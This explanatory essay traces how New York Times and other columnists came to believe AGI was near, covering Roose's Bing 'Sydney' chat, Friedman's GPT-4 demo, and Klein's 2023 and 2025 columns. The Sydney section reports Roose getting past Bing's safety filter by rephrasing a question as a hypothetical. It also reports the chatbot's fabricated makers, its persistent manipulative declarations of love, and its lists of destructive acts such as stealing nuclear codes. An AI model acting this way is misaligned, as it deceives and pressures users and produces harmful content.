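# Columnists' first-person accounts of coming to believe AGI is near

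## What the columns were and what their authors meant by AGI

Between 2023 and 2025, several well-known American columnists told their readers that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be only a few years away and that society was unprepared for it. By AGI they meant, roughly, an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. Most of these writers worked for The New York Times, and none was an AI researcher. Their evidence was largely personal: a long conversation with a chatbot, a private demonstration, or what people in AI companies and government had told them.

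A piece of this kind is a testimony column, an opinion piece whose case rests largely on what its author experienced or heard in person. News reporters also talk to insiders (people who work or recently worked in an AI company, or on AI in government, and may know what the public does not), but their job is to establish particular facts and get a response from whoever disputes them. *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, mentions two such news stories, in which The Wall Street Journal and Fortune reported that OpenAI's Orion project was behind schedule and disappointing, a specific claim that OpenAI could deny. A columnist can go further and draw an overall conclusion from everything they have seen and heard.

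Editorials also argue for a conclusion, but they give the newspaper's opinion, usually without a byline, so there is no individual author whose experiences could count as evidence. A forecast with a stated method gives a number, a date and some working that other people can redo. Readers of a testimony column have to rely mostly on the author's word and on the author's judgement about whom to believe.

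### Roose and DALL-E 2

Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the Times, published *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* (Roose, 2022) on 24 August 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. The column describes several days he spent with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that turns written descriptions into pictures. OpenAI had invited him to try it during its test period. He "quickly got obsessed" and spent hours asking for things like a suburban home shaped like a croissant and an 1850s daguerreotype of Kermit the Frog. He liked the program's rendering of "infinite joy" enough to plan on framing it.

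For his larger claim, that AI was improving quickly in many areas at once, Roose relied mostly on the public record, since his hours with an image generator showed little about other fields. AlphaFold, a system from Google's DeepMind, had predicted the structures of nearly all of the 200 million known proteins. More than a million people had signed up for Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code. Roose had also used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to write a book review for the Times, and doubted that the editors would have suspected anything without a warning.

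Roose also quoted two people who followed the field for a living, Jack Clark and Ajeya Cotra. Clark, co-chair of Stanford's annual AI Index report, compared the moment to spring turning into summer. Roose did not mention that Clark had also co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had in 2020 put the chance of "transformational A.I." by 2036 at 15 percent. The term meant AI good enough to bring large economic and social changes, such as eliminating most white-collar knowledge jobs. In 2022 Cotra raised the estimate to 35 percent, citing the rapid improvement of systems like GPT-3.

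Cotra's estimate and Roose's hours with DALL-E 2 appear in the same column, but they are very different kinds of evidence. Someone who thinks 35 percent is too high can dispute the steps in Cotra's reasoning and check the forecast in 2036. Roose's amazement was surely sincere, but it is harder to argue with. Readers could share it by looking at the pictures, but they couldn't derive a date or probability from it.

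Much of what the later columnists asked for is already in this piece. Roose wanted regulators to learn how the systems worked, companies to explain them without playing down the risks, and journalists to stop invoking Skynet and HAL 9000. If the companies would not open up, he wanted their engineers to go around their bosses and talk directly to policymakers and journalists. Something like this was happening by March 2025. *Q&A* (2025), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review, recounts that the Times columnist Ezra Klein told listeners that person after person from the AI labs and government had been coming to him to say AGI was about to arrive.

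In the 2022 column, Roose gives no estimate of his own for when AGI will arrive. The term appears once, where he summarizes sceptics who thought AGI was decades away, and he tells readers, "I'm not asking you to take a side in this debate."

### What the columnists were reacting to

Most of the later columns were about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. To build one, developers collect an enormous amount of text, split it into short pieces called tokens, and have a computer predict each token from the ones before it. After each round of predictions, the computer slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the correct tokens a little more probable next time. The resulting program can continue almost any text plausibly. The developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds to a question with a useful reply instead of,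 say, more questions. Plausible text is often but not always true, and these models' fluent answers are sometimes false.

Nobody programs a language model's skills by hand or can easily identify them by looking inside it. City Journal quotes the AI scientist Sam Bowman as saying that anyone who looks will "just see millions of numbers flipping around". Hands-on experience is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than of what a bridge can bear, which an engineer can calculate. The makers of a new model find out much of what it can do by trying it, as the columnists did.

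The releases that set off the columns came in two clusters:

- **November 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use. A million people talked to it within five days, and two months later it had 100 million users, according to *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists*, an essay that also quotes Roose's first reaction: "ChatGPT feels different."
- **February 2023.** Microsoft added a chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, to its search engine Bing. A long and disturbing conversation with it gave Roose the most famous of the 2023 columns.
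- **March 2023.** OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly more capable model than the one ChatGPT had started with.
- **Late 2024.** OpenAI brought out its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. In December it began selling access to the strongest of them, o1 pro, for $200 a month.
- **Early 2025.** In February OpenAI released Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes a report with sources. Google had launched one of the same name in December 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI soon had its own version.

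The public mood turned twice over the same period. Max Read, a tech critic who writes the newsletter Read Max, describes a wave of hype that lasted through most of 2023, then a backlash when the promised economic transformation did not arrive on the shortest promised schedules. He calls the columns of late 2024 and 2025 a backlash to that backlash. If he is right, and the columnists' own wording supports this, they were responding both to new products and to people, mostly on social media, who said that AI was useless or a fraud. A columnist could be right that those people were mistaken and still be wrong about when AGI will arrive.

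### The authors

Roose wrote about technology for the Times throughout the period. By October 2026 he had published *The AGI Chronicles*, which CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* describes as an account of the race to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task). Casey Newton founded the technology newsletter Platformer and hosted the Times podcast *Hard Fork* with Roose until the two left it for a new show about AI (Flynn and Fischer, 2026, *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR*). NPR (2026) announced that show, *Machine Gods*, in September 2026. Klein is a Times columnist whose interview podcast carried the best-known of the 2025 pieces, a conversation with Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI. Thomas Friedman, a Times columnist who writes mainly on foreign affairs, took up AI in 2023 after a demonstration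 of GPT-4. Joshua Rothman is a staff writer at The New Yorker who had profiled the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton before publishing the essay "Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?" in spring 2025.

These five relied on testimony to very different degrees. Newton's main contribution, Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (December 2024), opens at the Curve, a conference in Berkeley for AI engineers, safety researchers and people who had worked in government. Newton was struck there by how much critics who work on AI differ from those who write about it from outside. But most of the article's evidence is public, including ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, a quarter of a trillion dollars in planned infrastructure spending, and a file of news stories Newton had been keeping about uses of AI. Newton wrote that the file was the most persuasive. Rothman begins with private life. The opening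 of *Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?* (2025), as reprinted by RealClearBooks, describes a beach bungalow that belongs to Rothman's in-laws. It has escaped demolition, probably because eighty percent of the owners would have to agree to a sale.

The best-known examples come from The New York Times, which Read called "a huge driver of this most recent AI hype cycle" in the CJR interview. The Times had little legal interest in promoting AI, since it was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The columnists were not independent of one another, so their agreement should not be counted as five separate observations. Three of the five wrote for the Times, and a fourth hosted a show for it. Roose and Newton also shared a podcast and spent the same weekend at the Curve.

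Columnists elsewhere made similar appeals, usually with less personal evidence. On 6 May 2025 The Washington Post ran Megan McArdle's "If you haven't been worrying about AI, it's time to start preparing". According to Falls Church Independent's *Column by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), McArdle had been asking people what we are going to do about AI and told readers how they usually responded, so her column is at least partly a first-person account. In The Wall Street Journal that August, Peggy Noonan published "AI Is Here, and a Quiet Havoc Has Begun". The blog post *Quote of the Day* (2025) reproduces a passage in which she predicts that AI's harms, including unemployment, will force a political fight over sharing its profits.

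In another column, Noonan described the people building AI as brilliant in a narrow way "but cold at the core". She saw their character as itself a reason to worry, whereas Klein treated insiders as witnesses to what was coming.

Some first-person pieces fall outside the definition. *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, by the historian Niall Ferguson, starts from a Time magazine article that anyone could read, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that building superhuman AI under present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. By February 2026, columnists in the genre had begun to cite one another. One in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) urged everyone to learn what "agentic AI" was and referred them to a podcast episode by Roose on what AI was doing to the labour market.

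### What they meant by AGI

Buchanan told Klein that the standard definition of AGI is a system that can handle "almost any cognitive task a human can do." Roose's March 2025 column, which Read quotes, defines it in nearly the same words and presents that definition as the usual one. The columnists used this definition, though critics dispute it.

A cognitive task is work that people do by thinking, such as drafting a contract, finding the fault in a program or planning an experiment. Fixing a roof does not count. The word "almost" leaves room for exceptions. Roose's 2025 definition concerns only what the machine can do, not whether it is conscious. Consciousness had been the issue in 2022, when Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine after he claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient. In Roose's column that summer, the sceptics' "true A.G.I." was a machine capable of "thinking"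 for itself.

Two related terms are easy to confuse with AGI. Superintelligence is a much higher bar. Newton wrote about it in December 2024, while granting that no one knew whether language models would ever reach it. Cotra's transformational AI is defined by its effects on the economy, so a machine could meet Buchanan's definition of AGI some years before employers reorganised around it. Forecasts of when such milestones will arrive, which people in the field call timelines, can therefore look closer together or further apart than they are.

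Not all the columnists committed to a timeline. Klein relayed an estimate of two to three years. Rothman, speaking to the New Yorker editor David Remnick in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, described two possible futures. In the first, AI learns to improve itself and arrives within a year or two, too fast for anyone to intervene. In the second, "the technology just takes a while", leaving time to pass laws about it.

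## The 2023 columns, which began with a chatbot or a visit to its makers

The three best-known testimony columns of 2023 all ran in The New York Times: Kevin Roose's on 16 February, Ezra Klein's on 12 March and Thomas Friedman's on 21 March. Roose and Friedman each began with one encounter with a chatbot, while Klein drew on years of conversations with people who build AI. None of them said when AGI would arrive. Only Friedman's column contains the term, which is used by the man showing him the software.

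### Roose and Sydney

Microsoft announced its new Bing on 7 February 2023 and let a small group of testers use the chat feature. Roose, one of the testers, was impressed and wrote that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. Other testers were already getting strange results. Willison, in *Notes from Bing Chat*, dates the first report of people tricking the program into revealing its secrets to 10 February. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he started his own conversation after seeing screenshots from people testing the chatbot's limits. He chatted with it for two hours on the evening of 14 February, after a Valentine's Day dinner with his spouse.

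In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) called the conversation the strangest experience he had ever had with a piece of technology. The Times published the whole transcript, about 10,000 words, so readers could compare his account with what he and the chatbot had typed. Friedman and Klein could not offer readers a comparable record.

The conversation began blandly. Roose asked for the chatbot's internal code name, and it declined. He then asked, "is it Sydney?", explaining that the name had been widely reported. So when the chatbot later told him as a secret that it was really Sydney, it was repeating a name Roose had typed in his third message. It said it felt good about its rules and wouldn't change any. It also said it wished it could see images, starting with the Northern Lights.

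In his fifteenth message, Roose brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people hide and repress. The chatbot's first reply was doubtful ("I'm just a chat mode"). Roose then invited it to imagine that it had a shadow self and to be "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot began with a warning that this was "not the real me" and "just an experiment", then wrote the lines that made the column famous, among them "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive." In the column, Roose explained that this was what a shadow self would think if the chatbot had one, but he left out the warning.

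He then asked what destructive acts this self might enjoy. A list appeared and vanished, apparently because Microsoft's safety filter had caught it. Roose rephrased the question as a hypothetical and got a list that stayed on the screen, including wiping the data on Bing's servers and spreading misinformation. When he asked for something more extreme, the program wrote about making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes before the filter cut in again. A request to change the subject followed. Roose urged the program, "as a friend", to keep going, and apologised when the next reply called him "pushy or manipulative".

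The chatbot's next several claims were plainly made up. It described three of its makers, Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, and told a story about Alice ruining a birthday cake by using salt instead of sugar. When Roose pointed out that he couldn't find these people on the companies' websites, the chatbot answered that the names were aliases its makers used for security.

The chatbot declared its love in reply to Roose's forty-fourth message. He describes the declaration as arriving "out of nowhere", though two messages earlier he had written, "i trust you and i like you!" For much of the next hour he tried to change the subject, first to films and then to programming languages. He also mentioned that he was happily married, but the chatbot insisted that he wasn't and that his Valentine's dinner had been boring. Finally he asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him several paragraphs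 of sensible advice about handles and tines, then returned to the subject of love.

Roose knew that Sydney was not sentient, and suggested that the model might be drawing on science fiction or that his own questions might have pushed it towards unhinged answers. Until then he had thought that the biggest problem with these models was factual error, but now he worried that the technology would "learn how to influence human users", sometimes persuading them to do harm, and might eventually be able to carry out dangerous acts itself.

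He doesn't explain his reasoning, but the transcript suggests it. He asked how the program would hack into any system on the internet, as it had claimed it could. Before the filter stopped it, the chatbot began explaining that it would persuade bank employees to hand over customer data and nuclear plant employees to hand over access codes. A program that can only produce text could do a lot of damage this way if it were persuasive enough. Sydney didn't persuade Roose to leave his wife, and the worst effect he reports is trouble sleeping.

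### Microsoft's explanation and the limits on conversation length

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose the next day that he didn't know why Bing had declared its love, but that the conversation's length and wide range might have contributed. He thought that the further a user leads a model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. He called the exchange "part of the learning process" and said that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* is more critical, listing Sydney among failures that testing missed even though they look extremely obvious in hindsight.

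Microsoft gave a fuller account in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. Fortune (2023) dates the company's statement to that Wednesday, the day before Roose's column ran. Microsoft had found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replying in the wrong tone. It gave two likely causes. A very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model sometimes takes on the questioner's tone.

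Both causes make sense for a program that continues text, since in a chat that text includes everything both sides have typed. After an hour of secrets and hurt feelings, more of the same is a likely continuation. The second cause fits the first half of Roose's transcript very well, since he asked the chatbot about its dark desires and it described them. It fits the declarations of love less well, because they continued long after he asked to change the subject.

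On 17 February, the day after the column, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). A turn was one question and one reply. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Under the five-turn limit, Roose's conversation would have ended when he asked to see the chatbot's rules, ten messages before he mentioned Jung.

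Users complained, and Microsoft soon raised the limits a little, to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* later reported that several more increases had brought them to 15 and 150.

The exchange reached the front page of the Times, according to Fortune (2023). A year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose called the column probably the most consequential thing he would ever write. He wrote that Microsoft had given Bing "a lobotomy" and that other companies had stripped their chatbots of anything like a strong personality. The column surely added to the pressure, but he may be giving it too much credit, because before he published, Microsoft had already written about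 the trouble with long sessions and was considering a way for users to start over.

Klein, in a column that Portside excerpted, took a different lesson from the episode. He noted that Roose had wanted a good story and had prodded the chatbot until it supplied one, which embarrassed Microsoft. To Klein, this raised the question of whether such machines will serve the company that owns them or the person typing.

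### Friedman and the museum

Friedman watched Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, demonstrate GPT-4, which Mundie had early access to as a selected tester. Mundie was also on the board of Planet Word, a museum that Friedman describes as his wife's, and was preparing to brief the other board members on what ChatGPT would do to words and language.

The Times column was called "Our New Promethean Moment". Minnesota's Star Tribune reprinted it under another headline, and Friedman (2023), in *I just saw AI magic, and it's the future*, reports that Mundie told him what to conclude before the demonstration started. This was "mankind's greatest invention to date", Mundie said, and models like ChatGPT would keep improving and take people "toward a form of artificial general intelligence". Then he began typing. He asked GPT-4 to do the following:

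1. Summarise Planet Word and its mission in 400 words.
2. Do the same in 200 words.
3. Write it in Arabic, and then in Mandarin.
4. Write it in English again, as a Shakespearean sonnet.
5. Write it as an abecedarian poem, in which the first line begins with A, the second with B and so on to Z.

Each answer took a few seconds. Friedman decided that Mundie's description had been an understatement and, like Roose, slept badly.

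This was remarkable for a computer in March 2023, and it would have taught something to a reader who had never used a chatbot, but it was a narrow test. Every request was for the same small body of information in a different length, language or verse form, and the person choosing the requests already believed that the technology would change everything. Friedman graded the results himself. He wrote that GPT-4 had done the first summary "perfectly", and he doesn't say who checked the Mandarin. He praised the poem's "stunning creativity", but one of the six lines he printed, "Curious minds Planet flock to Word's embrace", has its words in the wrong order. The same line appears in The Irish Times' *Everything, everywhere is going to change all at once*. GPT-4 or someone copying the poem may have scrambled it.

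Friedman moves from the demonstration to the printing press in about four paragraphs. The demonstration reminded him first of Arthur C. Clarke's remark that sufficiently advanced technology looks like magic, and then of the tornado in *The Wizard of Oz*, which lifts up everything and everyone and sets Dorothy down in a world of colour. "We are about to be hit by such a tornado," he wrote. He calls this a Promethean moment, when new tools or ideas are so far ahead of the old ones that people have to change everything at once, including how they work, learn, govern and fight wars. His list of such moments in the past 600 years starts with the printing press, followed by the scientific revolution, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, nuclear power, and personal computing with the internet.

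Friedman doesn't mean the comparison with the printing press to be exact. He attributes the present change to a "technology supercycle" rather than a single invention. By this he means a growing ability to sense, digitise, process, learn, share and act, which manufacturers are putting into everything from fridges to fighter jets.

Mundie's demonstration showed that GPT-4 could write quickly and fluently in many forms, but it wasn't evidence for Friedman's claim that GPT-4 would change government and war. Friedman's one detailed example of AI solving a hard problem is AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that Roose had also cited in 2022. He compares its more than 200 million predictions with the roughly 194,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over decades. This is far better evidence of AI's importance than a poem about a museum, but AlphaFold is a different kind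 of system, built for one scientific problem, and its success doesn't show what a chatbot will be able to do. To connect the two, Friedman cites a 2021 Bipartisan Policy Center paper that called AlphaFold a "meta technology", one that can help with discoveries in virtually every discipline. He adds that "ChatGPT is another such meta technology," but offers no argument for it.

Friedman's worry about control doesn't depend on any of this. He pointed out that private companies are developing AI for profit, whereas governments developed nuclear energy and together built an imperfect but "not bad" system to keep it out of dangerous hands. He therefore wanted "complex adaptive coalitions" in which businesses, governments, educators, rival superpowers and moral philosophers would work out together how to get the best from AI and limit the worst. He didn't say who would convene these coalitions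 or what they could forbid. The column's mixture of Oz and Prometheus drew some mockery, including from Jacobin's *ChatGPT Will Never Replace Thomas Friedman* (2023).

### Klein and the people building AI

*This Changes Everything* (Klein, 2023) starts with a 2018 remark by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that AI might be more profound than electricity or fire. Klein doesn't describe a demonstration, but asks readers to "live, for a few minutes, in the possibility that he's right". The column came out two days before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the new model can't have prompted it, although Klein called GPT-4's abilities "stunning, and in some cases, chilling" in an audio commentary later that week.

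Klein's main sources are people working on AI, with whom he had tried to spend time regularly since moving to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018. He found a community "living with an altered sense of time and consequence". Many freely told him they thought their work might end in catastrophe. When he kept asking why they did it, many, though not all, said they felt a responsibility to bring this new form of intelligence into the world. He compared them to people casting spells who know they might summon demons and are "calling anyway".

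Klein used these conversations to report what the builders feared and why they carried on, whereas in 2025 he would use similar ones to establish when AGI would arrive. His access makes him a good witness to both the fears and the reasons. However, he doesn't name any of the people he talked to or indicate how many he means by "many."

Klein then considers that perhaps "These people are nuts." Cryptocurrency enthusiasts had also made enormous claims, about money, government and even dating, and those closest to the code had believed them most fervently. He answers that crypto's promises always concerned "an unlikely future" and had little to show in the present, whereas with AI people need only look closely at what already exists. He mentions DeepMind's protein predictions, which the journal Science named its breakthrough of the year for 2021, and a woman in San Diego who left her boyfriend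 within two months of downloading a companion chatbot.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI is a scam, but it doesn't address his original worry that people very close to a technology lose perspective on it. A technology can work and already matter a great deal while its makers are badly wrong about how fast it will improve or how likely it is to kill everyone.

### The survey behind Klein's 10 percent

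Klein also cited a 2022 survey that asked AI experts to estimate the probability that humans would be unable to control future advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 percent. Klein found this hard to fathom, though he had spoken to many people who put the probability even higher. He asked whether readers would work on such a technology.

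Klein quoted the question word for word and reported the median correctly. The question comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, the major machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17 percent. Only a random subset of respondents saw the question Klein quoted.

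Another subset answered a broader question about the chance that AI advances of any kind would cause extinction or disempowerment, and their median was 5 percent. The two answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, suggested that the difference might arise because different people answered each question and the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent. If many people answer either 5 or 10, a few more on one side can double the median. Grace summarised the two results as 5 to 10 percent, and Klein used the higher figure.

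His argument would have been almost as strong with a figure of 5 percent. The more serious doubts are about what any such number means. Publishing at a machine learning conference shows only that someone knows machine learning, and there are no past cases of human extinction to check their estimates against. The respondents also disagreed widely. Asked about the long-run effects of advanced AI, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, while 25 percent gave it no chance.

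The people who replied may also have been unusually worried. AI Impacts writes in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that it tried to prevent this by leaving AI risk out of the invitation and usually offering money, $50 in the final round. These steps help, but five out of six people it contacted still didn't reply.

Klein left out the same survey's forecast of when machines would match people. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2059 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a higher bar than AGI as the columnists later defined it, because it covers every task, rather than almost every task, and includes physical work. The answer also depended heavily on the wording. The estimate was 29 years when people were asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and 46 when they were asked for the probability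 within a given number of years. Even so, readers who had seen both results would have learned that the researchers whose fear Klein was reporting mostly expected it to take decades.

Klein later quotes Katja Grace, whom he calls an AI safety researcher, mocking people who are confident they can build a "god-machine" but think they can't coordinate a slowdown. He doesn't mention that Grace was one of the two people who ran the survey, so a reader could easily take the survey and the quotation for unrelated evidence.

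### "Years than decades"

The closest thing to a date in Klein's column is a quotation from Paul Christiano, who started the Alignment Research Center after playing an important part at OpenAI. Christiano wrote that most intellectuals "wildly overestimate" how long AI will take to go from having a "large impact on the world" to leaving it "unrecognizably transformed". He thought the transition was "more likely to be years than decades", with a real chance of months.

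Klein quotes this accurately, but Christiano was describing an interval that begins once AI already has a large impact. A hurried reader could think he meant that the transformation was only years away from March 2023. In an online discussion, Christiano guessed that there was a 15 percent chance of a "singularity" by 2030 and a 40 percent chance by 2040. When a reader who had taken "years than decades" to mean something sooner expressed surprise, Christiano replied that the phrase covered only that interval, and that AI's impact on the world was still very small by comparison.

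The source is Christiano (2022), *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a long response to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It lists 19 points of agreement, of which this is the eighth, and 27 of disagreement, many of them complaints that Yudkowsky was overconfident. So Klein was quoting a relatively moderate member of a very worried community. In the next sentence, which Klein didn't quote, Christiano added that a fast transition "doesn't seem like something we are collectively prepared for". Klein made the same point the main argument of his column.

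Klein thought that people deliberate at a natural pace and that much breaks when events move too fast for them, as he believed had happened with Covid. He therefore argued that humanity must either adapt to these technologies much faster or make "a collective, enforceable decision" to slow their development, and added that even doing both might not be enough. He said little about how either would work, but he explained at more length why slowing development would be hard. The big technology companies were racing one another, as were the United States and China, so anyone who proposed slowing down had come to seem childish.

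### What the columns claimed about 2023 and what they predicted

All three writers moved quickly between what AI could already do and what it would do later. The table separates the two.

| Column | About AI in early 2023 | About the future |
|---|---|---|
| Roose | Bing's chatbot could write about hacking and spreading propaganda but couldn't do either. Nobody might ever know exactly why it answered as it did. | AI will learn to influence its users, sometimes harmfully, and may in time carry out dangerous acts itself. |
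| Friedman | AI could summarise or answer questions about virtually every book in a second. Private companies controlled it, and society wasn't ready. | People will have to change how they work, learn, govern, commit crimes and fight wars. |
| Klein | Nobody understood these systems in detail. Asked cleverly enough, they would already give guidance on building biological weapons. | Coming systems will make those of 2023 "look like toys", and the world 10 or 20 years ahead has become impossible to foresee. |

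Most of the claims about the present were sound, and other people could check them. Friedman's was the least precise, because chatbots in 2023 would answer questions about almost any book, but often incorrectly.

The columnists differed in how firmly they held their predictions. Roose hedged the most. He wrote that he worried, that the technology would "perhaps eventually" become dangerous, and that for a few hours he had felt that AI had crossed a threshold. Klein allowed that developers might "hit a wall they do not expect" and based his argument on what would follow if they didn't. Friedman did not allow for that possibility and was unsure only whether the results would be good or bad.

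The columnists committed to very little on timing. Roose's column predicts no date and doesn't mention AGI, which comes up only in the transcript, where the chatbot praises OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for pursuing it. Friedman writes that his tornado is "about to" hit. Klein mentions 10 or 20 years, but as how far ahead people used to be able to see, and he doesn't say what will have happened by then. Roose returned to the subject a year later and wrote that the past year had been, in some respects, "a surprisingly tame one".

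## The 2025 columns, which said AGI was two or three years away

On 4 March 2025 The New York Times published Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former adviser on AI, under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Klein passed on an estimate that AGI would arrive in two or three years. Kevin Roose's column "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready" followed in the same paper on 14 March. Roose thought that by the end of 2027 some company would probably say it had built AGI. Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker and Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the Times, also wrote about AGI that spring, but neither wrote as someone who had come to believe it was near.

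### The people who called Klein

Klein began with the people who had been contacting him over the previous couple of months to say that AGI was close. In the description of the New York Times episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, he lists them as people who work in AI labs, researchers who follow that work, and former White House officials. They had long expected AGI in five to fifteen years, but now they said two to three, which would put it in Donald Trump's second term. They told him that the country wasn't ready.

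The strongest part of Klein's case is that his callers had shortened their estimates. Someone who always says that AGI is three years away tells us nothing new by repeating it. Klein's callers had previously expected it to take five to fifteen years, and their estimates fell by more than the time that had passed. Either they had seen something that surprised them or they had been swayed by the excitement of the people around them.

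Public statements showed the same shift. In January Sam Altman of OpenAI had said, "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had shortened his estimate from "as soon as 10 years" in the autumn to "probably three to five years away".

Put in order, Klein's argument runs like this:

1. People in the labs, and people outside who watch them closely, have cut their estimates to two or three years.
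2. At least one of these people doesn't work for an AI company and so has less reason to exaggerate.
3. Much of the technology already exists, and anyone can try it.
4. A machine that can do almost any cognitive task would change work, war and the balance of power between countries, in ways that nobody can foresee.
5. Society hasn't prepared, partly because nobody knows what preparing would involve.

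He concluded that people should take AGI seriously now, even if the date was uncertain. In the introduction, which Read quotes at length, Klein thought there was only "a good chance" that people would look back on AI as the thing that mattered in this era.

He aimed the point about existing technology at people who dismissed AI altogether. "It's not web3," he told them. "It's not vaporware." (Web3 was the cryptocurrency industry's plan for a new internet, and vaporware is a product that is announced but never delivered.) He was right that useful AI products already existed in March 2025, but that is consistent with AGI arriving in either 2027 or 2047.

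Klein gave listeners little support for the date besides what people in industry and government had told him. Marcus complained that, apart from those reports and a mention of a good experience with Deep Research, Klein never fully explained why he thought AGI was near. Read objected that insiders "have been whispering stuff like this for years".

Klein seems to have anticipated some of this when he chose Buchanan as his guest. Buchanan was one of the people who had contacted him, but Klein told listeners that Buchanan was "not being paid by the big A.I. labs" to say the technology was coming. Belshaw quotes the passage in *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away*.

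### What Buchanan claimed

Buchanan thought AGI, or something like it, was close. He told Klein that the Biden administration had been preparing for a technology it expected its successors to face. He thought it reasonable to look at the technology, "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that such a system was coming pretty soon.

Buchanan's date seems to have been looser than the one Klein's callers gave. According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, a newsletter article by a writer who used to work for Klein, Buchanan believed that transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade. Two to three years from the interview is spring 2027 to spring 2028. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so AGI could arrive up to almost a year after he leaves office and still fit Buchanan's forecast.

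Buchanan was firmer about the stakes. Marcus quotes him as saying that AGI would bring "profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities" and that American national security depended on staying ahead. He also warned that unchecked use of AI could encroach on people's rights, and worried about loose security around AI at San Francisco house parties. He cited the early railways to show that safety rules need not hold an industry back.

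Klein then asked what the government should do about AGI. He was frustrated that policy conversations begin with the claim that perhaps the most transformative technology in history will arrive in two to three years, and then "things get a little hazy." He noted that the Biden administration had done very little to hold AI back, since its measures were voluntary and it had asked companies only to share safety data. He asked why, if AGI was so big, nobody could quite explain what to do about it, except perhaps to control chip exports.

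Buchanan answered that there should be "an intellectual humility here". He said that officials need to understand what they are doing, and why, before they act, and that it is consistent to expect AGI soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He defended the chip controls as a "robustly good thing" that the administration could do early to buy time. It had also set up the AI Safety Institute, which he hoped would leave the administration's successors better equipped.

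Marcus took the remark about humility as a gentle rebuke to Klein for being too sure that AGI was near. Klein emailed him to suggest that Buchanan was unsure about what to do, more than about timing, and Marcus added a note conceding that Klein might well be right. The wording supports Klein, because a 14-point plan is a plan of action and Buchanan mentions it in the same sentence as technology that is "coming pretty soon".

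The interview did not fully support its headline, because Buchanan had left government in January and could describe what he and his colleagues had believed but not what the current administration knew. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, cites the interview in *The AGI Mythology* to argue that the US government, under both Biden and Trump, has been the "chief enabler" of American AI companies in their race to AGI.

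### What Roose predicted

Roose wrote, in words quoted by CJR, that he had "come to believe" that what was happening in AI was "bigger than most people understand". Elmer-DeWitt's *Kevin Roose has seen the future of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces Roose's forecast that "one or more A.I. companies will claim they've created an artificial general intelligence". Roose expected this "probably in 2026 or 2027, but possibly as soon as this year".

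Roose predicted an announcement, so his forecast comes true if a single AI company claims to have built AGI, even if most experts reject the claim. A company that built AGI without announcing it would not count. "Probably" must mean better than even odds, but Roose gave no figure. Companies also have business reasons to make or avoid such a claim. Max Read pointed out to CJR that OpenAI could end its partnership with Microsoft once OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI.

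Roose also expected AGI itself to arrive in 2026. AGIRecord, an online log of AGI forecasts, quotes a sentence from the column urging people to prepare even if AGI "arrives a decade later than I expect — in 2036, rather than 2026". The log records only this bolder prediction. A fair score needs both, since Roose could be right that a company would claim AGI and wrong about when AGI would arrive.

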